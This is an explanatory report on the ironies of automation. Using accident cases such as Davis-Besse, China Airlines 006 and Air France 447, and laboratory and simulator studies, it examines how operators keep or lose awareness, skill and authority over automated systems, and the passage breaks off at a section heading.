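# The ironies of automation: when added machine capability weakens or widens operator control

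## What are the ironies of automation, and what does an operator need in order to be in control?

The ironies of automation are problems that arise when engineers automate a process but keep a person, the operator, responsible for it. The operator might be a pilot, a control-room worker, or someone supervising an AI agent. The machine does the routine work, while the operator watches it and steps in when it fails, with less practice and less up-to-date knowledge than someone who had been doing the work all along. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge named these problems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

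### A takeover at Davis-Besse

On 9 June 1985 the crew of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had to perform a takeover, which means resuming a task that automation had been doing. This type of reactor sheds its heat through two steam generators, which can boil dry within minutes unless pumps keep feeding them water. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985), one of the two main feedwater pumps ran too fast and stopped at 1:35 a.m. Rising pressure then tripped the reactor. (A trip is an automatic shutdown or other protective action that begins when a measurement crosses a limit.) Soon afterwards the valves on the main steam lines closed spuriously, and the second pump, which ran on that steam, began to slow down.

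An automatic system was due to start the emergency feedwater pumps once the water in the steam generators fell to a set level. One operator had learned in training to trigger by hand any system that was about to trip automatically, which in this case would save some water. With the shift supervisor's permission, he went to a back panel with five identical pairs of buttons at knee height and pressed the top pair instead of the fourth. The top pair signals a loss of steam pressure, as from a broken steam line. The system responded as designed for two broken lines and cut both steam generators off from the emergency supply.

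The shift supervisor spotted the slip and corrected it in about a minute. By then both emergency pumps had stopped on overspeed, and two valves that should have reopened stayed shut. By 1:44 the crew had tried everything in the control room that might restore feedwater. Some ran to locked compartments deep in the plant and opened the valves there. Two others tried to restart the emergency pumps, which neither had done before, and failed until a more experienced colleague arrived and used a valve wrench. At about 1:51 a separate startup pump began supplying water to a steam generator, after nearly twelve minutes without any. There was no major damage to the plant and no abnormal release of radioactivity.

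It would be wrong to attribute this to operator error, because the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission team concluded that pressing the wrong buttons would have had no significant consequences if the equipment had worked. The team also credited the crew with preventing something worse.

Running such a plant is a form of supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, defines this as the work a person does to initiate, monitor and adjust processes that otherwise run automatically. Typically, the person sets the starting conditions and makes occasional adjustments, while a computer measures the process, works out corrections and applies them. In another version, the computer processes the data for display and turns the person's broad commands into detailed actions. In both, the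 operator still has to monitor the process and take over when necessary. The workshop's experts admitted to being "neophytes" at designing such systems, even though government and industry were already adopting them.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge finds two ironies in the efforts of designers who think people are unreliable and inefficient and so try to remove them from the system. The first is that designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems. The second is that designers can automate only what they know how to automate, so the operator is left with the rest. At one plant, for example, normal running and shutdown may be automatic, while the operator handles start-up and abnormal conditions. These leftover tasks were not chosen because people are good at them, and designers may have given little thought to how to support the person who has to do them.

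An operator who takes over from an automated system needs manual skill. Earlier studies compared experienced and inexperienced operators as they moved a process to a new level. The experienced operator made few actions and brought the output smoothly to its target, while the inexperienced operator's output swung back and forth around it. Bainbridge argues that manual skills fade without use, especially the judgement of how large a correction to make and when. A former expert who has been watching an automated process may therefore control it like a beginner. Such an operator has to act, wait for the result, and then work out whether a faulty plant or a clumsy correction caused a bad reading. Something has probably gone wrong when the operator takes over, so the job needs more skill than usual.

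Operators need to know how the plant behaves to diagnose problems. People develop that knowledge by using it and seeing whether it worked, and they retrieve it easily only if they use it often. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reports a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have.

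An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing now, as well as how it works in general. An operator in manual control keeps a running set of predictions and decisions in mind, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they were due to take over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over from failed automation doesn't have this time. They must either act at once on very little information or spend time finding out more, which the plant may not allow.

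Even where operators only have to watch and call someone better qualified if they see trouble, the supervisor they call will be out of practice too. She also writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms therefore have to detect problems, and someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Some plants make operators keep a written log of readings to hold their attention, but she observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

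She also argues that judging the computer's decisions is an "impossible task" for the operator. The plant has a computer because it decides better than a person, faster and on more variables. The operator cannot check those decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, there is little reason to think it is good enough to overrule it. This argument is slightly overstated, because a person who could never work out the best setting for a valve can still see that a tank is overflowing, and her own wording leaves room for judgement at that level. But the operator cannot catch a subtly wrong decision before its effects appear. Where someone must follow the details, she recommends having the computer decide by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even if this is somewhat less efficient.

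Bainbridge describes a paradox: automation gives the operator a task that only someone already in direct control could do. Practice would solve part of the problem, through short periods of hands-on control in each shift or through simulators. Operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience thinking about the process during normal work, but those whose automation rarely needs help get almost none. Bainbridge therefore calls it "perhaps the final irony" that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

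### What the paper rests on, and what became of it

The paper is five journal pages long, including references, and Bainbridge reports no experiment of her own. Her claims have uneven support. The contrast between experienced and inexperienced operators comes from a 1974 collection of process-control studies, and the half-hour limit on watching comes from vigilance research that Mackworth published in 1950. She gives no source for the operators who arrived early, or for the decay of manual skill, which she treats as common knowledge. In a passage on morale, she mentions operators at one plant she knew of who switched the process to manual on the night shift unless management was present. The final irony is an inference, which she hedges.

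Some of the evidence she cites suggests that automation can help. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. Her argument explains how an operator could lose control, but not how often this happens or how much control the operator loses. Evidence on those questions has to come from other researchers' monitoring experiments and measurements of skill loss.

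Its influence is easier to document. In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), Barry Strauch traces it in later research on operators who are out of the loop (who have not been controlling the system and so lack current knowledge of it), people's tendency to defer to automation, and the loss of skills. He found 1,800 works citing the paper on Google Scholar in November 2016, compared with 564 for a 1980 paper by Wiener and Curry that had raised several of the same worries about flight decks.

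Bainbridge discussed no specific accidents, but Strauch, who investigated accidents for the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes several. On one cruise ship, the captain and staff captain entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system, then widened the limits on steering to silence its alarms. They handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge. When the ship began to turn much harder than before, the mate switched the automation off and steered by hand, as operators are generally told to do in an unfamiliar situation. His corrections set off increasingly large swings. The ship heeled to 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. The mate's situation was very close to that of the out-of-practice operator Bainbridge described in 1983, who sets a process oscillating and cannot tell whether the fault lies in the system or in his own corrections.

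Strauch also describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger inputs until it reached its limit and disengaged. The aircraft went into a spiralling dive, and the pilots recovered only just in time. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can hide a failure by correcting against it until the trend is beyond control.

These cases show that the mechanisms Bainbridge described do occur, but because they were chosen to illustrate her theory, they cannot show how common the pattern is. The ironies can also occur in an industry that is getting safer. Strauch reports that accidents in aviation, refineries and nuclear power became rarer over the decades in which automation spread, and he credits better hardware, procedures, oversight and training, among other things. Two or three major airline accidents a year were not unusual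 in the United States when Bainbridge's paper came out. By the time Strauch wrote, the most recent fatal jet accident there had been in 2013.

Others have applied the idea to new fields. Baxter and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, reviewed three areas of technology and found that speed and reliability had improved but the ironies remained. They added one from cloud computing, where cheap computing resources can make systems less dependable when developers bypass company procedures. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend the argument to training, procedures and design, citing evidence that breaking a procedure can be safer than following it in situations its writers did not imagine. Bainbridge had similarly thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

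### Awareness, skill and effective authority

Operator control is the ability to bring about an outcome the operator chooses in the time available. It requires situation awareness, manual and diagnostic skill, and effective authority. Situation awareness means perceiving the state of a system, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Effective authority is the power to make a decision or an override take effect in the situation that actually arises, whereas formal authority is the right to decide or override under rules or design documents. This three-part division is the report's own way of organizing the evidence, not Bainbridge's or Strauch's. Bainbridge wrote mostly about awareness and skill.

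At Davis-Besse, the crew was short of each of the three at some point. The display that should have given them the critical data on the steam generators was already out of service that night. The remaining level gauge ran from 0 to 250 inches, and the emergency procedure depended on a reading of 8 inches. Once both generators were dry by that standard, the procedure called for a drastic alternative, pumping water straight through the reactor and letting it out inside the containment building. The shift supervisor knew and trusted this method, but he did not realise that the conditions for it had been met, and he expected feedwater back at any moment. As for skill, the operator who pressed the wrong buttons had never actuated that system before, and the simulator he had trained on did not include it.

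Authority failed in a different way. The operator had formal authority, because his supervisor had given him permission to start the emergency feedwater. But by 1:44 no control in front of him could make the water flow. That changed at about 1:51, when the assistant shift supervisor had made the startup pump ready and the operator could switch it on. In the meantime, effective authority had moved down to the pump rooms, where two men stood at the right valves without knowing how to open them. The supervisor upstairs had found the original mistake within a minute, but this didn't help while the valves stayed shut. The second mate on the cruise ship had the watch and a helm that responded, but he didn't know what settings the captain had left.

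A list of what a system can do is therefore a poor guide to how much control its operator has. A system's option set is all the outcomes that some sequence of commands and actions could make it produce, but the operator controls only those outcomes that he or she can reliably choose from in time. Until January 1985, for example, an operator at Davis-Besse could start the plant's startup pump from the control room with a single switch. The company then isolated the pump because it was concerned about a pipe break in the rooms that housed the emergency pumps. After that, starting it meant opening four valves and fitting fuses, at four different places in the plant. The plant could still do everything it had done before, but operators who walked through the new procedure needed 15 to 20 minutes, and the steam generators can boil dry in five. On the night the pump was needed, the assistant shift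 supervisor completed the procedure in about four minutes.

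## Does more automation leave operators worse off when it fails?

If Bainbridge was right, the more work the automation had been doing, the harder operators should find it to take over. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tested this by giving people different amounts of automation for the same task and then making the automation fail. The results from students in laboratories mostly support her. Researchers have much less evidence on pilots, air traffic controllers and plant operators, and they have been arguing about it since 2018.

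### How researchers grade automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the best-known scale of automation in 1978, in an MIT report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Its ten levels run from a person doing everything to a computer acting alone. The table paraphrases the levels and applies them to a hospital system that can run a drug infusion.

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
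| 1 | Nothing: the nurse works out the treatment and sets the pump |
| 2 | Lists all the possible treatments |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one treatment |
| 5 | Starts the recommended treatment if the nurse approves |
| 6 | Gives the nurse a limited time to veto, then starts |
| 7 | Starts the treatment, then informs the nurse |
| 8 | Starts the treatment and informs the nurse only if asked |
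| 9 | Starts the treatment and informs the nurse only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Chooses and acts alone, whatever the nurse does |

These levels mostly describe who chooses an action and who carries it out. They leave out the work that comes before a choice, such as noticing that something is wrong. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An alarm that draws attention to a patient's abnormal readings automates part of the first stage. Software that combines the readings into a diagnosis automates analysis, and software that recommends a treatment automates the choice of action. A pump that delivers the drug by itself automates the last stage. Each stage can be automated to a different level, so a doctor might choose a treatment unaided after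 a fully automatic diagnosis.

The degree of automation combines stages and levels. One system has a higher degree than another if, all else equal, it does more at the same stage, reaches a later stage or covers more stages. This definition can be used to rank systems, but not to measure how far apart they are. Some pairs can't be ranked at all, such as a machine that makes the whole diagnosis and leaves the treatment to the doctor, and one that leaves the diagnosis to the doctor and then suggests a treatment.

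Real workplaces are harder to grade by level of automation. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology tried to calculate the levels for six scenarios from a 1998 nuclear simulator study, which a team of plant experts had already classified. They measured how often and for how long each kind of automatic device had been active, then combined the figures in various ways. None of their formulas matched the experts' classification, and they could give a scenario almost any level by changing the formula.

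Practitioners have had similar trouble. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) reports that several airlines wrote policies around fixed levels of automation and later dropped them, because pilots switch the autopilot, autothrottle and other functions on and off in combinations that can't be ranked from least to most automated. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. Laboratory researchers can avoid the problem by building several versions of one system that differ in known ways.

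### The 2014 meta-analysis

Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 such experiments in a meta-analysis in 2014. Few of the original papers gave the size of their effects, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment, first by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom, and then by how well people did. Conditions tied on performance unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

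The team then measured how well the two rankings agreed, using a statistic called Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of conditions and checks whether the more automated one also had the higher result. With a correction for ties, the formula is

τ = (C − D) / √(A × R)

where C is the number of pairs that agree, D is the number that disagree, A is the number of pairs that differ in automation and R is the number that differ in results. Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation, and people do significantly better with the highest than with the other two, which tie. Two pairs agree and none disagree, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82. Perfect agreement gives 1, perfect disagreement gives −1, and a value of 0 means no overall tendency either way.

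The team averaged the taus of the separate experiments, with these results:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Direction as automation increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.509 | up in 12, no relation in 3, down in 1 |
| Performance after takeover | 9 | −0.337 | down in 5, little or no relation in 3, up in 1 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | down in 5, no relation in 4, up in 2 |
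| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.242 | down in 6, no relation in 4, up in 2 |

Wickens calls this pattern the lumberjack effect. In his 2021 NASA talk, *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, he describes automation as helping while it works and hurting when it fails. Of the four results, the benefit during normal operation has the strongest support. Nine experiments tested for harm after operators take over, and barely more than half found it.

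An average of −0.337 means that where experiments found a difference, it more often went against the more automated condition, not that performance fell by a third. The difference could be a fraction of a second or a crash. The team also used one-tailed tests, which check for an effect only in the predicted direction. The results for takeover (p = 0.031) and situation awareness (p = 0.049) pass the usual 0.05 threshold, but neither would if the tests allowed for an effect in either direction. The evidence on awareness is also weaker because the team counted some errors as signs of lost awareness, including failures to notice that the automation had given bad advice. Part of the link between poor awareness and poor handling of failures is therefore built into the measure.

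Onnasch and her colleagues suggest that most of the harm comes when a machine goes from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared systems before and after that step, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after takeover. They think people who still choose their own actions stay aware enough to manage when the automation breaks down, so they advise keeping operators involved in decisions wherever a takeover matters. They also reject Endsley and Kiris's simpler 1995 suggestion that a medium level of automation is best, because they found no degree of automation that brought benefits without some risk.

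The explanation is plausible, but the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a takeover. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran both, and two of the three also co-wrote the meta-analysis. The figure should count as a promising result from one research group.

### Professional crews in a nuclear simulator

Of the 18 experiments, 14 used students, one used Air Force personnel who were new to the task, and three used experts. Only one of the expert studies, of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a complete breakdown, and it found no difference between degrees of automation. The meta-analysis cites a study of airline pilots, by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), as an example of better routine performance and worse performance under failure, but its table scores that study only on routine performance.

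Jamieson and Skraaning took this as a reason to doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to complex work. They published their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), using data from a 2002 experiment. Eight licensed crews of three worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the plant and its control room. Each crew carried out procedures manually and with three increasing degrees of help from a computerised procedure system.

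In each scenario the crew spent about half an hour testing the valves that relieve pressure in the reactor. One valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to close a second valve in the same line, called a block valve. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant then brought the relief valves into use, so the stuck one could drain coolant. The problem came up again later, when the reactor tripped. The task was hard enough to separate good crews from bad, and some never found the block valve. Crews with more automation were no slower and no worse at handling the fault, and their workload did not change. Their situation awareness went up, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

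An earlier experiment in a French simulator had pointed the same way. Jamieson and Skraaning report that its automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. They acknowledge that most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, that each worked alone, and that nobody had to use the automated procedures. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. Observers identified 17 events in which operators had probably fallen out of the loop, but the researchers reviewed these events and concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. The study did not include a comparison with less automation.

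The original team, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), disagreed in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is degree of automation). Their main objection was that the automation had not failed. A valve stuck open, but the procedure system kept running and gave no bad advice. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid is gone or wrong, whereas a working aid for managing faults might well help people handle a stuck valve, and more of it might help more. They also noted that the experiment had no measure of routine performance, as Jamieson and Skraaning had acknowledged, so it could not show whether crews were trading one kind of performance for another.

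They were also right to distrust the rise in situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and Jamieson and Skraaning compared the ratings with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the meta-analysis had itself accepted very indirect measures of awareness, which is a fair criticism but doesn't make their own measure any better.

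Eight crews is also a small sample for concluding that there is no effect. In their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the experiment may have been somewhat weak statistically. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series, which by their calculation gave a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. They again found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This largely resolves the objection about sample size, though the analysis could have missed smaller effects. More data of the same kind could not resolve the objection about the valve.

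The operators' own reports are awkward for Jamieson and Skraaning. Operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty as automation increased, and the trend was statistically clear. Wickens and colleagues thought this deserved more weight. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the operators may have been unused to the new system or disliked it. Either could be true, but experienced operators often notice that they have less spare capacity before their results show it. A designer would be unwise to ignore their reports just because they closed the valve in time.

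### What counts as an automation failure?

The disagreement over the valve led to a wider one about what counts as automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers had been using the term either too narrowly or too broadly. The narrow definition covers only breakdowns of the automation itself, while the broad one covers any behaviour the operator did not expect, so almost every bad outcome qualifies.

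They proposed sorting failures by how they arise. In an elementary failure, a single automatic function stops working or gives wrong output, perhaps because of a programming error or a loss of power. In a systemic failure, the automation may work as designed while something it depends on does not. In the 2009 crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, for example, the automatic systems were acting on incorrect sensor data. A third group covers breakdowns between people and automation, such as a hidden mode, where a setting changes how the system responds without the operator realising. They put slips and misunderstandings by people and organisations in a separate category. The stuck valve fits the systemic group fairly well, because the automation could not go on when the plant did not meet the conditions for the next step of the procedure.

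Fifteen commentaries followed. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error in the Context of the Skill, Rule and Knowledge Taxonomy*, offered a different classification but agreed on the practical point that operators care about what the automation does for them and experience any loss of that help as a failure. Kanaan and Donmez applied the categories to 93 failures that researchers had staged in driving experiments and found that only two were systemic. Skraaning and Jamieson noted that none of the fifteen defended the usual laboratory practice of having an automatic function stop or go wrong for no apparent reason.

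This weakens the strongest objection to the nuclear experiment without removing it. The crews did face a realistic kind of failure, and more automation did not make them worse at handling it. But their procedure system worked throughout, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how a crew would cope if its computer recommended the wrong step without showing any uncertainty, or if the crew had to go back to paper halfway through an emergency. The laboratory studies do mostly test sudden losses and obvious errors, but their results may not carry over to a machine that works correctly on bad data.

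### Rail signallers and air traffic control

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2015), in *Impact of Automation*, tested professionals on a system they used every day. Six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there, worked on a training simulator. In one condition, they set the route of every train by hand. In another, the system sent trains along fixed routes the signaller had set up beforehand. In the most automated condition, the system used the timetable to choose routes and settle conflicts between trains. Each session lasted 30 minutes, and halfway through, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station.

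The signallers did better with automation. Their average score, measured against the timetable, was 75% by hand, 82% with fixed routes and 85% with full route setting. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, and two of the six signallers did best with fixed routes. Workload, which they rated from 1 to 9, fell with each increase in automation. When the platform closed, workload rose most with full route setting, from 1.8 to 3.7, but it was still lower than in the other conditions.

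These signallers stayed in charge of the route-setting system by blocking it with reminders, a software feature that stops it from sending trains over a chosen piece of track. Reminders are meant as a safety device, but signallers also use them to force the automation into the decision they want. In the experiment they spent far more time on reminders with full route setting than in either of the other conditions. Balfe and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, because no validated test existed for signalling. The simulator also gave only one score for the whole session, so they could not separate normal running from disruption. The experiment is good evidence that automation helps professionals overall, including in a session that goes partly wrong, but it doesn't test how well signallers take over, because the automation never shut down.

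An experiment at the University of Western Australia complicates the idea that the more automated a system is, the worse operators do when it fails. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) had 192 people keep aircraft apart in a simulated airspace. Some had a system that highlighted aircraft on course for a conflict or a near miss but left them to resolve the conflict. Others had a more automated system that resolved conflicts for them, and the rest had both. The automation failed only once for each person, which matters because people are often poor at catching a first failure and better at catching later ones.

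The share of people who missed the failure was 42 percentage points higher with highlighting alone than with only the conflict-resolving system, although on the lumberjack account those with highlighting alone should have coped best. They seem to have relied on the highlights to decide where to look, so they missed conflicts that weren't highlighted. When the conflict-resolving system failed but the highlighting kept working, people with both systems noticed the failure about 24 seconds sooner than people with only the conflict-resolving system, and fewer missed it altogether. When both systems failed together, more people missed the failure.

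The earlier paper *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness* found the more familiar pattern, in which people took longer to detect a coming collision after a failure if the automation had done more than gather information. The two results are compatible if performance after a failure depends on which part of the job people have stopped doing. A person who no longer scans the screen will struggle when the highlighting fails, however many decisions they still make. The degree of automation is at best a rough guide to how well people will cope with a failure, and it can be misleading.

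For professionals, the benefit of automation in normal running is better established than any extra harm when it fails. Accident reports such as those Strauch collected show that trained crews can lose track of an automated system. But investigators have no matching voyage or flight with less automation to compare, so accidents can't show whether each further step of automation makes it harder for a crew to take over. The experiments with professionals haven't shown that it does, but they can't rule it out either, because there are too few of them and most test the wrong kind of failure. A designer can't use the −0.337 to predict how a licensed crew will perform, and the nuclear experiment is no evidence that such a crew would manage if its procedure system gave bad advice.

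A better test would assign professional crews to different degrees of automation, measure their normal work, and then have the automation itself fail once without warning. Each crew could be surprised only once, so it could be tested with only one degree of automation, and the experiment would need dozens of crews. Balfe and her colleagues had trouble finding even six signallers because the signal box was short of staff.

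## Why do operators lose track of what an automated system is doing?

In Bowden and colleagues' experiment, the people who relied on highlighting seem to have missed conflicts because they stopped scanning the rest of the screen. Operators' attention can also lapse when very little happens, and even a person who watches closely may understand less than one who is doing the work. Some automation gives little sign of its current mode or of how large a correction it is making, so even a careful operator has almost nothing to notice. These problems need different remedies, since a rest break helps a bored operator but not a pilot whose display shows the same two digits for a gentle descent and a steep one.

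### Boredom and complacency

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention applies to a person whose only task is to watch. Most operators also have other work, which creates a different problem. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

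In one experiment, an automated routine caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either low or high, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. The researchers call this complacency, meaning that people check a system too little because they assume it is working. The constant group included people whose routine always caught a low share, so complacency may not require a good record. It may be enough that nothing prompts a person to look again.

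When participants only had to monitor the automation, they caught its failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. So they were able to detect the failures, but when they had two other tasks to do, they stopped checking often enough. This result doesn't refute Bainbridge's point about boredom, because an experimenter has to stage enough failures to measure detection, whereas a real operator may wait months for one.

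Automation bias, a closely related problem, affects people who use automated advice. They may fail to act because the aid did not alert them, or follow its advice when it is wrong. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

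Telling operators to trust the machine less would not solve the problem either. The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), which drew on Bainbridge's work among others, points out that nobody can run a system in real time without some confidence in it. Between checks, the operator has to assume that the system is behaving as expected, because checking everything continuously is impossible. Operators who trust the system too little become overwhelmed, but they miss what is really happening if they trust it too much, so they have to keep adjusting their level of trust. An operator who has never seen the automation fail has little evidence for making that adjustment.

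### Watching instead of acting

Paying attention may not be enough to keep track of an automated system. In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions, and varied how much control people kept. When the expert system failed and people had to decide for themselves, those with poorer situation awareness took longer. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

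Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely explanation was the shift from active to passive processing. Other possible explanations included boredom, complacency and changes in the information people received. Someone choosing a route must work out what each piece of information means for the choice, while someone watching a program choose can see the same information without doing that work. This explanation fits Bainbridge's account of what manual operators keep in mind, but it is an interpretation of the results, and navigating with an expert system is much simpler than flying an airliner.

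Air France 447 shows how badly a sudden handover can go. On the night of 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest. The 2012 final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 UTC the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

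The two pilots could see that their airspeed readings were unreliable. The one at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already stalled and falling. The warning stopped when the measured speed became so low that the system treated the data as invalid, and it could start again when a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

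The BEA concluded that the crew never recognised the stall and so never did what was needed to recover. The airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute, and the altitude and attitude instruments kept working. But the pilots had to work out what was wrong while already flying by hand, and their own inputs were making things worse. We can't tell from the accident how much of their failure to recognise the stall came from having only watched the automation beforehand. The BEA also found that they had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, so lack of skill is a competing explanation.

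### Drivers who look away

Cars provide much more data than airliners. Many now have partial automation that steers and controls speed, while the driver must supervise and be ready to take over at any time. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, to compare partially automated driving with manual driving.

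With the automation on, drivers looked less at the road ahead and the mirrors, and more at places away from the road. The overall difference was about half a standard deviation, conventionally a medium-sized effect. It did not depend on drivers looking at the instrument panel, which a supervisor might have good reason to do. The analysis found no sign of publication bias and no significant difference between simulators and real roads.

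The evidence that drivers turn to other tasks, such as using a phone, is weaker. These tasks increased slightly overall, but the increase came mainly from three simulator samples. The seven samples from real roads showed no significant change, and there were signs of publication bias. Mental workload was about the same with and without automation. This does not fit well with the idea that drivers look away because supervising leaves them with little to do, though Vasta and Biondi still think boredom may partly explain why they look away.

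In *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, Downes (2025) describes a simulator study at Macquarie University in Australia that comes closer than the evidence above to measuring how well drivers handle danger. Participants covered about six kilometres in automated and manual modes. Those using automation rated their own situation awareness higher but travelled further before reacting to hazards, both those they could anticipate, such as a car with its indicator on, and surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

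George Nasser, who led the study, thinks drivers misunderstand what the automation does and so overestimate how ready they are. By contrast, the nuclear operators in Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty as automation increased, although their performance held up. This may be because the operators were licensed professionals and the drivers were not. A driver who feels fully aware has no reason to look up, so car makers can't rely on drivers to notice when their attention has slipped.

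### The hidden imbalance on China Airlines 006

The Boeing 747 that Strauch described losing power in one engine at 41,000 feet was China Airlines Flight 006. On 19 February 1985 it was about ten hours into a flight from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people on board. At about 10:11 Pacific time, after some turbulence, the automatic system advanced the throttles. Three engines responded, but the outer engine on the right wing did not, and a minute and a half later it flamed out.

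With less thrust on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder. The autopilot could use only the controls on the wings that roll the aircraft, and could turn the control wheel no further than about 23 degrees. The flight recorder data in the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, show what happened next:

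| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° left | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left, as the captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |

Until almost 10:14 the aircraft was close to level. The attitude indicator looked normal, and the heading had changed by only about 4 degrees in nearly three minutes. Apart from the falling airspeed, the only sign of trouble was the position of the control wheel, which reflected the autopilot's growing corrections. The captain did not have his hands on the wheel and did not regularly check it. If he had been flying by hand, he would have had to make those corrections himself.

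After that, the attitude indicator showed the aircraft rolling further and further to the right, but the captain was watching the airspeed indicator next to it, where the reading had dropped from about 250 knots to 221. He disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster, and the aircraft rolled over and dived into cloud, falling more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The captain and first officer saw their attitude indicators spin and thought the instruments had failed. The flight engineer wrongly concluded that the other three engines had failed too. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, once he could see the horizon. Two people were seriously injured.

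The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments, and that over-reliance on the autopilot contributed. It also concluded that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control. According to his training manual, he should have trimmed the rudder and disengaged the autopilot after the engine failed, and he had more than three minutes to do so. The same engine had lost power on two earlier flights without any loss of control.

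The investigators found that the evidence did not support boredom or tiredness as an explanation, even though it was after two in the morning in Taipei and the crew had spent most of the flight monitoring. The captain was alert and had followed the engine problem and the falling airspeed closely, but he was focused on the wrong instrument.

### Two modes on Air Inter 148

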